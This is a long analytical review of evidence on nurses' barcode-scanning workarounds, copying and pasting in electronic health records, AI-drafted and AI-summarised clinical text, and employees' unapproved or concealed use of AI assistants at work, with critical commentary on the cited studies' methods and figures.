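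None of the workarounds was malicious. Staff reported them often, suppliers knew about many of them, and the committees overseeing the system discussed them routinely. But people tend to blame the user when they write up an incident. Roberts, Kinlay and colleagues reviewed 109 incident reports from Australia about nurses who hadn't recorded a dose when they gave it. User factors appeared in 72 of the reports, organisational factors in 25 and system design factors in 13. The reports may be accurate but incomplete, since the person writing one usually knows who missed a step but may not know why the laptop was in another room. A hospital that relied on them alone would probably conclude that its staff needed more training.

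### How often nurses work around the check

Koppel and colleagues didn't measure how often workarounds happened, but van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) did, in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*. Three trained pharmacy students observed medication rounds in four of the eight Dutch hospitals that were using barcode systems when the researchers planned the study. The nurses knew they were being watched, but not exactly what the observer was recording. The data cover 5,793 administrations by 272 nurses to 1,230 patients, and in 3,633 of the administrations (62.7%) the nurse used at least one workaround. The most common kind, at 36%, was a departure from procedure, such as scanning nothing. Another 28% involved the patient's barcode, often because the patient had no wristband, and 11% involved the drug's barcode or ignored warnings.

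*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same 5,793 administrations, gives the rate as 66% in its abstract. The 2020 paper's 62.7% is safer to quote because that paper also gives the count behind it. Either way, the nurses worked around the check on most doses, six times the share that Koppel and colleagues found in the override logs. The studies covered different hospitals, countries and decades, so the gap doesn't measure what the logs missed, though it is in the direction one would expect.

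The Dutch rate depends heavily on local rules. The researchers quoted Kobayashi and colleagues' narrow definition of a workaround but counted any departure from the ward's written procedure. Those procedures differed between hospitals, as Van der Veen and colleagues showed in the protocol. If a patient was asleep, one hospital told nurses to leave the drug at the bedside, record it as given and check at two in the morning. Two others told them not to record it and to write a note instead. Recording a sleeping patient's dose as given would therefore count as a workaround in those two hospitals but not in the first.

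In some of the hospitals, short-stay surgical patients didn't wear wristbands, and staff attached the wristbands to the medication cart instead. Koppel and colleagues would have called this a risky workaround, but it was the written procedure in these hospitals, so an observer comparing nurses' actions with the rules would have recorded no deviation.

### Do workarounds cause errors?

The 2018 paper found that doses involving a workaround had higher odds of an error, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06 (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so three times the odds doesn't mean that errors were three times as likely. Estimating how many more errors to expect also requires the baseline risk.

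If nurses make an error in 5% of doses when they follow the procedure, the odds of an error are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.06 gives 0.161, which converts to a risk of 13.9% (0.161 divided by 1.161). About 14 doses in 100 would have an error with a workaround, compared with five without. Using the confidence interval, the figure would be between about 12 and 17.

The 5% is a reasonable assumption. The protocol gives an overall error rate of about 10% under barcode systems, counting doses both with and without workarounds. If nearly two-thirds of doses involve a workaround and the odds ratio is 3.06, that overall rate implies an error rate of just under 5% for doses without one. If the error rate without a workaround were 10%, the rate with one would be about 25%, or two and a half times as high.

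The association is fairly precise, but it doesn't prove that workarounds cause the extra errors. An overworked nurse may both skip scans and forget tablets. The adjustments planned in the protocol covered the hospital, type of ward, day, time of the round, type of drug, route and number of drugs per patient. They did not include the number of patients per nurse, which had the strongest association with workarounds in the 2020 paper.

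The kinds of error also raise doubts about whether skipping scans caused them. Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors, drugs that nobody had ordered 8% and wrong doses 6%. If the main problem were unscanned drugs missing the check, there would probably be more wrong drugs and wrong doses. Skipping a scan can lead to an omission, for example if a nurse records all the doses at the start and then forgets one, but it seems at least as plausible that a hurried nurse would do both without one causing the other.

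The definitions of a workaround and an error may also overlap. The protocol's examples of workarounds include an interrupted nurse forgetting a patient, which is also an error because the patient misses a dose. The protocol also defines a workaround as a departure from the ward's procedure and includes departures from hospital policy among errors. If the observers applied these definitions literally, they would have counted some events as both, which would raise the odds ratio even if no workaround caused an error.

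The workarounds may still have done harm, since giving a drug without scanning anything very likely lets through some mistakes that the scanner would have caught. But the observers had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to. The study is good evidence that workarounds and errors occur together, moderate evidence that some workarounds lead to errors, and weak evidence about serious harm. A hospital should not expect to remove two-thirds of the errors in the doses concerned simply by enforcing scanning.

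### Patients per nurse

Nurses used a workaround in 2,221 of 2,626 administrations (85%) when a ward had six or more patients per nurse, and in 1,412 of 3,167 (45%) when it had five or fewer. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.61 (95% confidence interval 2.90 to 10.83). Because workarounds were common even in the less busy group, that ratio corresponds to a risk a little under twice as high.

It makes sense that workload would matter, since scanning takes time and a nurse with more patients has less of it. Workload may also explain why nurses used workarounds in 94% of administrations between six and ten at night, compared with 54% in the morning. Koppel and colleagues also listed inadequate staffing as a cause, but their evidence came from interviews and the failure analysis, and staffing was not among the override reasons they counted. The logs are unlikely to show this cause, since a nurse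 choosing from a list of reasons is more likely to pick a faulty barcode than to write that the ward is short of staff.

However, the average number of patients per nurse was four and five in two of the Dutch hospitals and six and seven in the other two, so comparing busy nurses with less busy ones largely meant comparing one pair of hospitals with another. Each hospital also had its own software. The analysis adjusted for differences between wards and between nurses, which should remove some of this problem, but it didn't adjust for hospital.

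Other signs of workload gave mixed results. The number of drugs per patient made no clear difference. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest that workarounds were more likely on busy weekdays than on quiet Sundays. However, Saturday also had higher adjusted odds than Sunday, and Tuesday, Thursday and Friday did not differ clearly from Sunday. In the raw counts, Sunday had the highest share of workarounds, at 70%.

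Workload is still the most plausible of the causes that a hospital could change. It is probably a more useful target than individual nurses, since nurses with more than two years' experience worked around the system about as often as newer ones. The researchers propose testing its effect by having pharmacy technicians give the drugs on randomly chosen wards. Without a trial like that, nobody knows how many workarounds a hospital would prevent by giving each nurse fewer patients. Anyone counting unread AI drafts in a clinic could at least record the number of visits in each session to see whether the two rise together.

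### What has persisted

The Dutch observations ended in 2016, so hospitals have had time to improve their equipment. Reviews published in 2025 suggest that many of the same problems remain, although the reviews contain less new evidence than readers might expect from their dates.

*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. Eight described workarounds, including spare wristbands, barcodes taped to computers, silenced alarms, and nurses typing in a barcode's number instead of scanning it. One of the eight is Koppel and colleagues' own study, so some of these examples come from it. Five of the others are better evidence that workarounds persisted, because they date from 2017 or later. The literature search took place in November 2022, so the review can't show what has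 happened since.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, another 2025 review, repeats the Dutch figure of 62.7%. It cites the same observations, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

Equipment problems still explain some workarounds. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a 2024 study of children's wards, describes staff who needed to print new wristbands on admission but often couldn't because the printer wasn't working. Colleagues borrowed laptops for other tasks, and spilt liquid medicines made labels unreadable. Koppel and colleagues had found similar problems, including smudged barcodes and missing scanners, about two decades earlier.

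Kuitunen and colleagues also found that comparing how well wards or nurses used the barcode system was a barrier to using it, and that some staff felt guilt or stigma when they couldn't complete the procedure. Comparing override rates can mislead managers about which ward is safer, and it may also give nurses a reason to prefer a workaround that leaves no record.

Feelings like these also affect what staff will say. For *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), Debono, Greenfield and colleagues spent 91 full or partial shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals with electronic medication systems. They routinely saw nurses using workarounds, yet some nurses denied using or tolerating them. Embarrassment may explain some of the denials, but the researchers point out that nurses used to solving problems alone may not think of their solutions as workarounds. Koppel and colleagues also recognised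 that their study would not have counted a workaround that a hospital had already adopted as its best practice.

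## Copying and pasting in medical records

A doctor who copies yesterday's note into today's is often using a function that the record system provides for that purpose, whereas a nurse who scans a barcode taped to a doorjamb is breaking a rule. Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, distinguish copying and pasting a passage from copying forward, which brings a whole earlier note into a new one for the clinician to update. Boonstra and colleagues classed copying as a workaround, but staff in the Dutch hospital they studied were pasting text when they were meant to enter the data in separate fields. Where a hospital permits copying, clinicians depart from the intended use when they sign yesterday's text as today's without updating it.

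Copying and pasting in medical records can have serious consequences. In *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, MacDonald comments on a patient whose nurse wrote on the ninth day in hospital that the patient could not move either leg and that the team knew this. On the thirteenth day, a scan finally showed a large collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord. The patient left hospital almost completely paralysed below the base of the neck. MacDonald groups the case with others in which staff misused functions that copy text or fill it in automatically.

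### Measuring duplication

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed every note that staff at Penn Medicine, a health system in Pennsylvania, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The 104,456,653 notes covered nearly two million patients and contained 33 billion words, 50.1% of which repeated earlier text about the same patient.

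The method moves a window of ten words along each note, one word at a time. If the same ten words appear in the same order in an earlier note on that patient, or earlier in the same note, all ten count as duplicates. Suppose a note consists only of the sentence "Patient remains on heparin infusion with target unchanged and no sign of bleeding." If the next day's note is identical, all 13 words are duplicates. If the doctor changes "heparin" to another drug, none are, because every ten-word window in the note includes that word. In the middle of a long copied paragraph, the same change would leave only the drug's name counted as new, even though it might be the most important word in the note.

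The method misses paraphrases and summaries, so 50.1% probably underestimates how much the notes repeat. The sources of the repeated text are less certain. Steinkamp and colleagues attributed 54.1% of it to the same author and 45.9% to someone else, treating the most recent earlier note with the same words as the source. If a resident (a doctor in training) copied a specialist's paragraph on Monday and again on Tuesday, the first copy would count as the specialist's text and the second as the resident's own. On the other hand, two clinicians who use the same template may look as if one had copied the other.

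The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the collection starts in January 2015 and its first notes had few earlier ones to match. But other evidence also points to growth. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.7 million notes at Oregon Health & Science University. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Among about a million notes that could be compared with the same author's previous note on the same patient, the median share of identical text rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

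### Character-level source records

Matching two texts doesn't show how the second came to resemble the first, but some record systems track the origin of text as the clinician writes. The widely used Epic system assigns each character in a note to one of 12 categories of origin, which researchers usually combine into three. Copied text is what the writer pasted from elsewhere in the chart. Templated text comes from a standard template or from a link that automatically fills in information such as the latest laboratory results. Direct text is what the writer typed or dictated.

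An early study of these records covered 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco. The National Academy of Medicine's *Characterizing the source of text in electronic health record progress notes* describes the tool as working "character-by-character". ECRI (2017), a patient safety organisation, reported the published result that 18% of the text in a typical note was typed, 46% copied and 36% imported. *How original*, a conference report on the same notes, puts the copied share at 50% and the imported share at 33%.

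Source records also show that templates account for much of the repetition in the outpatient study, so a clinic that disabled pasting would leave most of the cause in place. More than half of the median note in 2018 was identical to the previous one, but only 14.7% of outpatient text was copied, while 55.9% was templated and 29.4% was typed. The two measures cover different sets of notes, so they aren't directly comparable.

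*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of record to study 60,127 notes from one intensive care unit, also at Oregon Health & Science University, from 2017 to 2022. In residents' notes, copied text rose from 42% to 56%, while typed or dictated text fell from 18% to 9%. The median resident's note also grew, from 9,196 characters to 11,092. Multiplying the lengths by the shares suggests that the text residents typed or dictated fell from about 1,650 characters per note to about 1,000. Senior doctors' notes stayed short, and their share of copied text did not change.

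If text passes from one author to a second and then a third, even this record may credit the second author with writing it, as Grattan and colleagues point out. The record can also be hard to use in bulk. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, explain that Epic's reporting database links each note to the templates and earlier notes it drew on, but doesn't mark which passage came from which source. Matching passages to sources afterwards is difficult because a writer may insert only part of a template, take overlapping text from several sources, or make small edits after inserting the text.

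Cahoon and colleagues wrote a program that compares each note only with its linked sources and looks for matching passages of at least 50 characters. It found 86% of the templated characters that reviewers had marked by hand. They did not measure its accuracy on copied text because they had no reliable reference for comparison. An investigator planning this kind of audit should therefore find out early whether the hospital can export marked passages or only links and totals.

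### Errors in copied text

Source records show how much text staff copied, but not whether it was accurate. To check accuracy, Grattan and colleagues selected 180 notes that residents wrote in 2022, 15 from each month, and excluded seven because the patient had left the unit that day. A reviewer hid the typed and templated text and compared the copied text with medication records, laboratory results, radiology reports, specialists' advice and signed orders.

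The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the 173 notes (86%), or about three per note. Most (450) were in the assessment and plan, where the doctor interprets the patient's condition and sets out the treatment.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | The patient is receiving an antibiotic, but the plan doesn't mention it |
| Commission | 143 | The note reports "no new imaging", copied from two days earlier, but the patient had two X-ray studies in the last day |
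| Out of date | 58 | The note says the patient has improved and is coming off a heart drug, but the patient has since got worse and staff have restarted it |

The share of copied text was weakly correlated with out-of-date errors (0.22), but omissions and errors of commission were no more common in notes with more copying. These results depend heavily on how the reviewer sorted the errors. For example, "No new imaging" was presumably true when someone first wrote it, so the reviewer could just as well have counted it as out of date.

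The study covered one unit of one hospital and had a single reviewer, so nobody checked whether a second person would have found the same errors. The reviewer couldn't check some statements, such as what patients said about their symptoms, which probably led to an undercount of errors. Omissions, however, may have been overcounted. If the typed text stayed hidden while the reviewer looked for gaps, an antibiotic that the resident had typed into the plan could have counted as missing.

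The study also did not count errors in typed text, so it can't show that copying produces more errors than typing. It did not assess how serious the errors were either. The Joint Commission's *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs* cites a study in which copying led to 2.6% of the diagnostic errors that sent patients back for unplanned care. Errors in copied text may therefore be very common, while harm that investigators can trace to them is fairly rare.

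In 18 of the 173 notes, the physical examination section consisted entirely of text from another author. The resident may have examined the patient and agreed with every word, but a reader could not tell from the note.

### Why staff copy

Corby and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians and students in 2023, again at Oregon Health & Science University. Most gave time as the main reason for copying. One faculty member called it "a survival mechanism", and another said it would be impossible for trainees to avoid it. Interviewees also copied to keep a team informed from one day to the next, and to reproduce radiology reports exactly rather than risk misstating them.

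They described pressure to see more patients without more time to write notes, and legal, billing and regulatory demands that have turned the note into what some called a patient's Wikipedia. Medical students got mixed messages. Residents encouraged them to learn the shortcuts early, while some faculty wanted them to write their own notes so that they learnt to think.

All interviewees said copying could introduce errors, and some admitted forgetting to update text they had copied. They worried about pasting into the wrong patient's chart, using colleagues' words without credit, and signing things they hadn't properly read. Several called copying a "necessary evil". Corby and colleagues describe this conflict as moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own standards because the job seems to leave no choice.

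The interviewees had volunteered after an earlier survey. The hospital was then discussing whether to restrict copying, which may have encouraged people to defend it. Only two interviewees were residents or fellows, although residents wrote most of the copied text in the intensive care study.

One faculty member reported copying more when busy. The intensive care data support this only weakly. On days when residents had more notes to write than they usually did, their notes were much longer, but the correlation between this extra workload and the share of copied text was only 0.07. The correlation with the share of templated text was 0.23, so busy residents seem to have relied more on templates.

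### Habit or adaptation

Steinkamp and colleagues argue that duplication is a rational response to badly designed records. The system requires each clinician to write a new document for every visit or hospital day. Information that stays true, such as a history of heart failure, will get lost in old notes unless someone copies it into the latest one.

Their best evidence is that duplication varied with the type of note. Daily progress notes and nursing care plans, which must be both comprehensive and frequently updated, were mostly duplicated text. Notes about single events, such as operations and telephone calls, contained much less. But a telephone note contained only 42 new words on average, so a reader would have to open about 12 to find 500 new words, whereas a single admission note contained 798. If a hospital prevented copying and changed nothing else, the same facts would be spread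 over more documents.

Copying could still harm patients, even though it makes sense for the person doing it. It saves the writer time, but the reader has to work out which of six identical paragraphs is current. A doctor with ten patients whose records are of median length would have nearly 43,000 words to read. Steinkamp and colleagues accept that copying can do harm, and warn that a wrong statement can be copied so many times that nobody can correct every copy. They want to replace the stack of notes with a shared document that clinicians edit and that keeps its earlier versions.

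The two views differ mainly on the remedy. Training should reduce copying if it is a bad habit, but if it is an adaptation, it will continue until the requirements change. Easing the requirements has had mixed results so far. The US government relaxed its billing rules partly to shorten notes, but the average note was 8.1% longer in April 2023 than in May 2020, according to an Epic report covered by Healthcare Dive. Still, 40% of providers wrote shorter notes. Some of the pressure may come from elsewhere, or clinicians may keep old templates and habits after the reason for them has gone.

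### Restrictions and bans

From July 2016, the record system at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taiwan blocked staff from saving progress notes that were more than 70% similar to earlier ones. *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the measured rate of copying fell from 35.7% in the six months before the rule to an average of 23.7% over the next two and a half years. The rate dropped for about eleven months, rose for about three, and then fluctuated, but stayed well below its original level.

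Clinicians also took longer to finish other documents at first. The share of discharge summaries finished within three days fell from 93.7% to 90.6% during the first phase, then mostly recovered.

Readmissions for the same disease within 14 days fell from 3.46% to 1.5%, while deaths and length of stay didn't change. Something other than the rule probably caused much of the fall in readmissions. There was no comparison hospital, and this one also completed its move to electronic records in 2017. The fall in readmissions didn't track the fall in copying either. In the first phase, average copying fell by nine percentage points and readmissions by about a fifth. In the second, copying averaged only four points lower and was climbing again, yet readmissions fell by two-thirds.

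Grattan and colleagues cite this study when they say that bans have reduced readmissions, but they don't consider bans a lasting solution. Corby and colleagues say that removing the copy function isn't viable, because so many people depend on it and hospitals can't easily take it out of the underlying system. A similarity limit would also be easier to evade now than in 2016, because a clinician could ask an AI assistant to reword yesterday's note, and the new version might pass the check with all the same errors.

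Some hospitals have instead limited what carries forward. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Reducing Copy and Paste in Progress Notes* describes a template that copies only the assessment and plan into the next day's note, for the clinician to edit, and leaves the other sections blank. The average copied share fell from 34% to 21% within 30 days. That is a large drop, but 30 days is too short to rule out a rebound like the Taiwanese hospital's, which came only after about a year. The template also carries forward the sections where Grattan and colleagues found most of the errors, so its safety depends on whether clinicians edit them.

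*Less Is More*, also from the Society of Hospital Medicine, describes a New York hospital that combined a simpler template with a teaching session for new doctors. The copied share fell from 49% to 45%. Neither project's results show whether notes became more accurate, and a lower copied share is weak evidence that they did.

### Source records for AI-written text

AI scribes may reduce copying by giving clinicians a fresh draft for each visit. The emergency department study *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted notes, though it did not assess their accuracy. The existing categories don't fit AI drafts well. A draft that a clinician pastes from a separate app might count as copied, and one that arrives automatically might count as templated, even though a model wrote both and neither appears in an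 earlier note.

Readers can't be expected to spot AI-generated text in medical records. In *The detectability paradox* (2026), clinical experts distinguished AI-generated medical reports from human-written ones with only 60% accuracy, when guessing would give about 50%. A software classifier reached 98%, but that figure may not carry over to notes in which a model drafted one paragraph, a resident copied another and someone else edited both.

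Recording the origin when the text enters the note would be more reliable. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) shows how this can work in a test setting. The researchers put markers around each sentence before a model rewrote it and kept the markers in the result, so they knew exactly which characters the model had produced. But they marked whole sentences, whereas a clinician may change only one word of a model's sentence, such as the dose.

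The mark would also have to stay with the text when it is copied. If a resident pastes an AI scribe's paragraph from Monday's note into Tuesday's, a system that credits the most recent author would attribute the model's text to the resident. A useful record would keep the original source and add each later step. It would also identify the model version and the recording or notes it used, so that someone who found an error could look for others like it.

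A single "AI-generated" label would not distinguish a doctor's paragraph that a model has tidied from a model's paragraph that a doctor has checked, or from one that nobody has revised. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) recommends recording separately what happened to the wording, how someone produced the text and how someone reviewed it. Software could record the first two, but review is harder to record because reading a draft, unlike editing it, may not leave a trace.

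Clinicians also need to see these marks while they work. Corby and colleagues' interviewees asked for copied text to appear in a different font, with its author's name shown prominently. The same display could show which sentences came from a model.

### Copied errors in AI summaries

AI assistants now read medical records as well as add to them, so an old error can reach a new summary without anyone pasting it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how models handle a record that already contains repeated or AI-written text. They asked models to summarize 300 hospital admissions from a US research database that predates language models. They also inserted extra text into the records, up to half of the total, and compared the summaries.

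Copied notes and template text made little difference to the output, but AI-written summaries of the same length, in the same places, made it worse. When the summaries filled half the record, the accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets. The overall effect was modest, about half the variation between runs, but a measure of word overlap fell for all seven models. The harm disappeared when a model merely reworded copied notes, so the problem seems to lie in what AI summaries include or leave out, not in their style.

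This doesn't show that copied errors are harmless to AI summaries, because the researchers scored each summary as a whole, and one stale sentence such as "no new imaging" would hardly change the score. In a second experiment, they added a diagnosis that the record didn't support, worded as an unresolved possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of summaries when the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. The usual quality scores barely changed.

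The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, stating it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, given that *A prebill control plane for record integrity* (2026) warns that expressions of uncertainty can disappear from AI-assisted notes. But even a possible diagnosis can lead to tests. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to prompt unnecessary investigation or change the patient's care. The numbers are small, the errors were artificial, and the researchers used models they could run on their own computers, not the strongest available.

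Summarising can also introduce errors. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) collected 147 sets of comments on chart summaries from ten physicians. The comments were mostly positive, but they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". If a doctor pastes that summary into the next note, the error becomes part of the record and will look like a doctor's opinion.

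Removing duplicates before a model reads the record would shorten it but only partly address its errors. Cahoon and colleagues' program cut the text in a sample of 1,000 patients' charts by 47.3%, and models extracted facts from the shortened charts about as well as before. The program keeps the first copy of each repeated passage, so statements that were wrong from the start remain. Statements that were once true would be less misleading, because "no new imaging" would appear only under the date when someone first wrote it.

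## Unapproved tools, new purposes and hidden use of AI assistants at work

When an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a personal phone and types the answer into the company's system, the company has a record of only the answer. A hospital, by contrast, can find copied text in its own records. Most evidence on how staff adapt AI assistants therefore comes from surveys and interviews, and there is less of it than there is on barcode scanning. The best exception is a company that kept the text of every query its staff sent.

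### Unapproved tools and personal accounts

Unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI, is the use of AI tools or accounts for work without the organisation's approval. In the simplest case, an employee opens a public chatbot because the employer offers nothing similar. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, also describes unapproved use through personal accounts and through AI features inside software that the organisation already runs. Both are easy to miss. If an employee uses a personal account for a chatbot that the firm has licensed, the screen looks much the same but the firm gets no log. A built-in feature may arrive in an update to software that the firm approved years ago.

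*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts how Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Because the uploads came before the ban, the case shows why employers worry, but not how staff behave under a ban.

In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), Cha, Jackson and colleagues interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025. Eight worked for companies that had banned generative AI, and five of them admitted using it covertly. Three interviewees described using it on a personal laptop and keeping it off company devices.

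Their reasons had a lot to do with accessibility. Screen readers read a page aloud one piece at a time, so finding a message posted during a meeting can take many keystrokes while colleagues wait. One interviewee tried to avoid AI unless an inaccessible tool left no choice. Another worked at a company that encouraged AI use but couldn't use its in-house version of ChatGPT, which didn't work with their assistive technology. Checking only whether the employer had supplied a tool would have missed this problem.

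Five out of eight is weak evidence of how often people ignore bans, because the sample is tiny and these interviewees had more to gain from AI than most of their colleagues. But the interviews do show that a ban can move use to devices the employer can't see. Managers who know about covert use may not report it. One interviewee who sometimes supervised other employees had ignored it several times and expected to keep doing so as long as the work seemed to improve.

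### Approved tools for new purposes

An employer may assess a general assistant for only a few tasks, but it responds to almost any request. Suppose a hospital approves a chatbot for drafting letters and rotas, and a junior doctor asks it how much of an antibiotic to give a patient with failing kidneys. The answer may well be right, but the hospital has never tested the chatbot on such questions. A search for unapproved software would miss this, because the doctor is using an approved product on an approved account.

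People in other professions also put professional questions to general assistants. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least weekly. A senior accountant asked ChatGPT and Copilot about accounting principles during audits, then confirmed the answers with colleagues. A human resources officer at an agricultural institution had AI tools explain farming terms for reports to investors. The researchers excluded people whose employers prohibited AI but didn't establish which tasks the employers had assessed. The interviews are good evidence that this practice occurs, but they can't show how often it departs from what the employer intended.

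Four of the people Cha and colleagues interviewed worked for companies that allowed only models that had passed internal checks. One of them benefited greatly from a particular use and feared that describing it in detail would bring restrictions. This person told the company only that they would write some code for themselves using the models, and called this description "a beginner-friendly version" of the plan. The company's records would then show an approved model and a true but vague purpose. Such records can be complete without showing what people do, and a stricter approval process may give staff more reason to be vague.

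### Reshaping inputs and chaining tools

People also change what goes into an assistant, or pass its output to another tool, to get past a limitation. One of Xia and colleagues' interviewees, a data analyst at a mental health charity, used ChatGPT to write spreadsheet formulas and code for Excel. Early on, the analyst was sure the answers were right, but then found that they weren't. A wrong formula keeps producing results long after the chat ends, and nothing in the cell shows that a model wrote it.

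Lee and colleagues give the fullest account of reshaping inputs in their study of the university employee whose script summarised a staff development fund's records so that Copilot could answer questions about them. The number of rows was one obstacle, but the researchers doubted that a model with more room would solve the problem, citing evidence that models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long input.

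The employee found the technical work easier than the office politics. On an earlier project, a manager known informally as an expert on IT tools had suggested connecting the employee's work to a centrally managed system. The employee took this as an attempt to bury the project in bureaucracy and declined. The manager later questioned the employee's job title in public, and a senior leader insisted on zero cost and central approval. Progress once stopped for months until a senior academic stepped in. The employee eventually took the project to academics in other faculties and a university-wide research centre.

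Someone else might see the manager's suggestion and the approval requirement as ordinary care over staff records. Even so, the account shows that a dispute can decide whether a workaround becomes an official improvement or stays private.

Lee and colleagues argue that the script was not really a deviation. The makers of general AI models deliberately leave them unfinished, and someone has to fit them to each workplace, as the employee did with the script. Unofficial systems have often replaced official ones, as when a department keeps its own spreadsheet instead of using the finance system. The script did not replace an official system, because Copilot could not have done the job without it.

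The researchers accept that the employee also created a shadow system, which duplicated some of what official systems hold or do. The shadow system hid the work that made Copilot useful, so anyone judging Copilot by its results would have overestimated its abilities. It also made the team more dependent on Copilot.

The argument is a persuasive description of what happened, since no supplier could have known how this fund kept its records. It is a weaker defence of the workaround, because almost any workaround completes something. For example, a nurse who keeps spare barcodes on a doorjamb is completing a scanning system whose wristbands tear. That a workaround completes a system is a good reason to look at it closely, but whoever decides whether to keep it still has to consider what it puts at risk.

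The script could also stay in use after it is no longer needed. If a later version of Copilot could handle the whole log, staff would still get answers based on summaries until someone who knew about the script removed it. Lee and colleagues recommend official channels where staff can show adaptations like this one. Someone would then at least know that the script exists.

### Removing the signs of AI use

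Xia and colleagues found two motives for removing signs of AI use from finished work, and one person can have both.

They call the first concealment, hiding AI use to avoid other people's disapproval. A trainee solicitor avoided telling older colleagues about using AI because they would ask why the trainee hadn't looked things up in books. The second is critique, in which people remove signs of AI use because they think the model's work isn't good enough. A marketing coordinator didn't feel confident passing on ChatGPT's text without checking it and adding a personal touch. A university lecturer used a list of words that are supposed to reveal students' use of AI, such as "delves" and "underscores", to keep those words out of the lecturer's own writing. Some interviewees saw the ability to remove such signs as proof of expertise. The paper's title comes from the lecturer's remark that nobody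 knows when a very clever person has used AI.

Critique can improve the work, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it spares coworkers from "workslop", careless AI output that someone else has to repair. It also means that the least skilful AI use is the easiest to spot, so a manager who judges by style will probably catch beginners and miss experienced users.

When people hide their use of AI, their colleagues can't learn from how they did the work. One software engineer got the idea of using Copilot to write tests from a team meeting where people compared how they used it. Another interviewee only found out that colleagues used AI by seeing it on their screens. A social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't mention it. "She thought I was a genius," the manager said, and saw the reputation as an advantage. The colleague got a working formula but didn't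 learn the method, and had no particular reason to check the formula as AI output.

Xia and colleagues argue that such silence also leaves the organisation unable to judge how much its staff use AI, detect errors or make sensible policy. They didn't measure any of these losses, and 19 interviews can't show their size. But the reasoning is plausible, and interviewees did describe the missed conversations.

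Some people don't mention using AI at work even though they aren't trying to hide it. One analyst would gladly have explained how AI had helped, but colleagues only wanted the answer. A professor thought that talking about AI over coffee would be as odd as talking about Excel. An investigator who treats every undisclosed use as concealment will misread people like these, who would probably describe their methods if asked.

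### What the surveys measured

The best survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). KPMG is a consulting firm, but academics at Melbourne led the research. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page reports a sample of more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, and the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that the survey began in November 2024. The researchers asked employees who used AI how often they had done various things at work. The first column of figures counts everyone who didn't answer "never", including those who answered "rarely".

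| What employees had done | Ever | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided revealing that they had used AI tools | 61% | 42% |
| Used AI tools without knowing whether it was allowed | 56% | 38% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 55% | 39% |
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 48% | 34% |
| Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% | 31% |

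The widely quoted figures come from the "ever" column, so the 61% includes people who once left AI out of a conversation as well as people who hide their use of it every day. Similarly, the 58% of employees who reported using AI "regularly" include people who use it every few months. Only 31% used it weekly or daily.

Another much-quoted figure is that 70% of employees who use AI at work use free public tools, while 42% use tools their employer provides. People could choose more than one answer, and the question was about how they got access, not whether anyone had approved it. In the same survey, 41% of employees said their organisation had no policy or guidance on generative AI, so some of the 70% may have broken no rule. The share who reported breaking a policy, 44%, is a closer measure of unapproved use, but it depends on people knowing the policy. More people said they had uploaded company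 information than said they had broken a rule, perhaps because some employers allow uploads and some employees don't realise that theirs doesn't.

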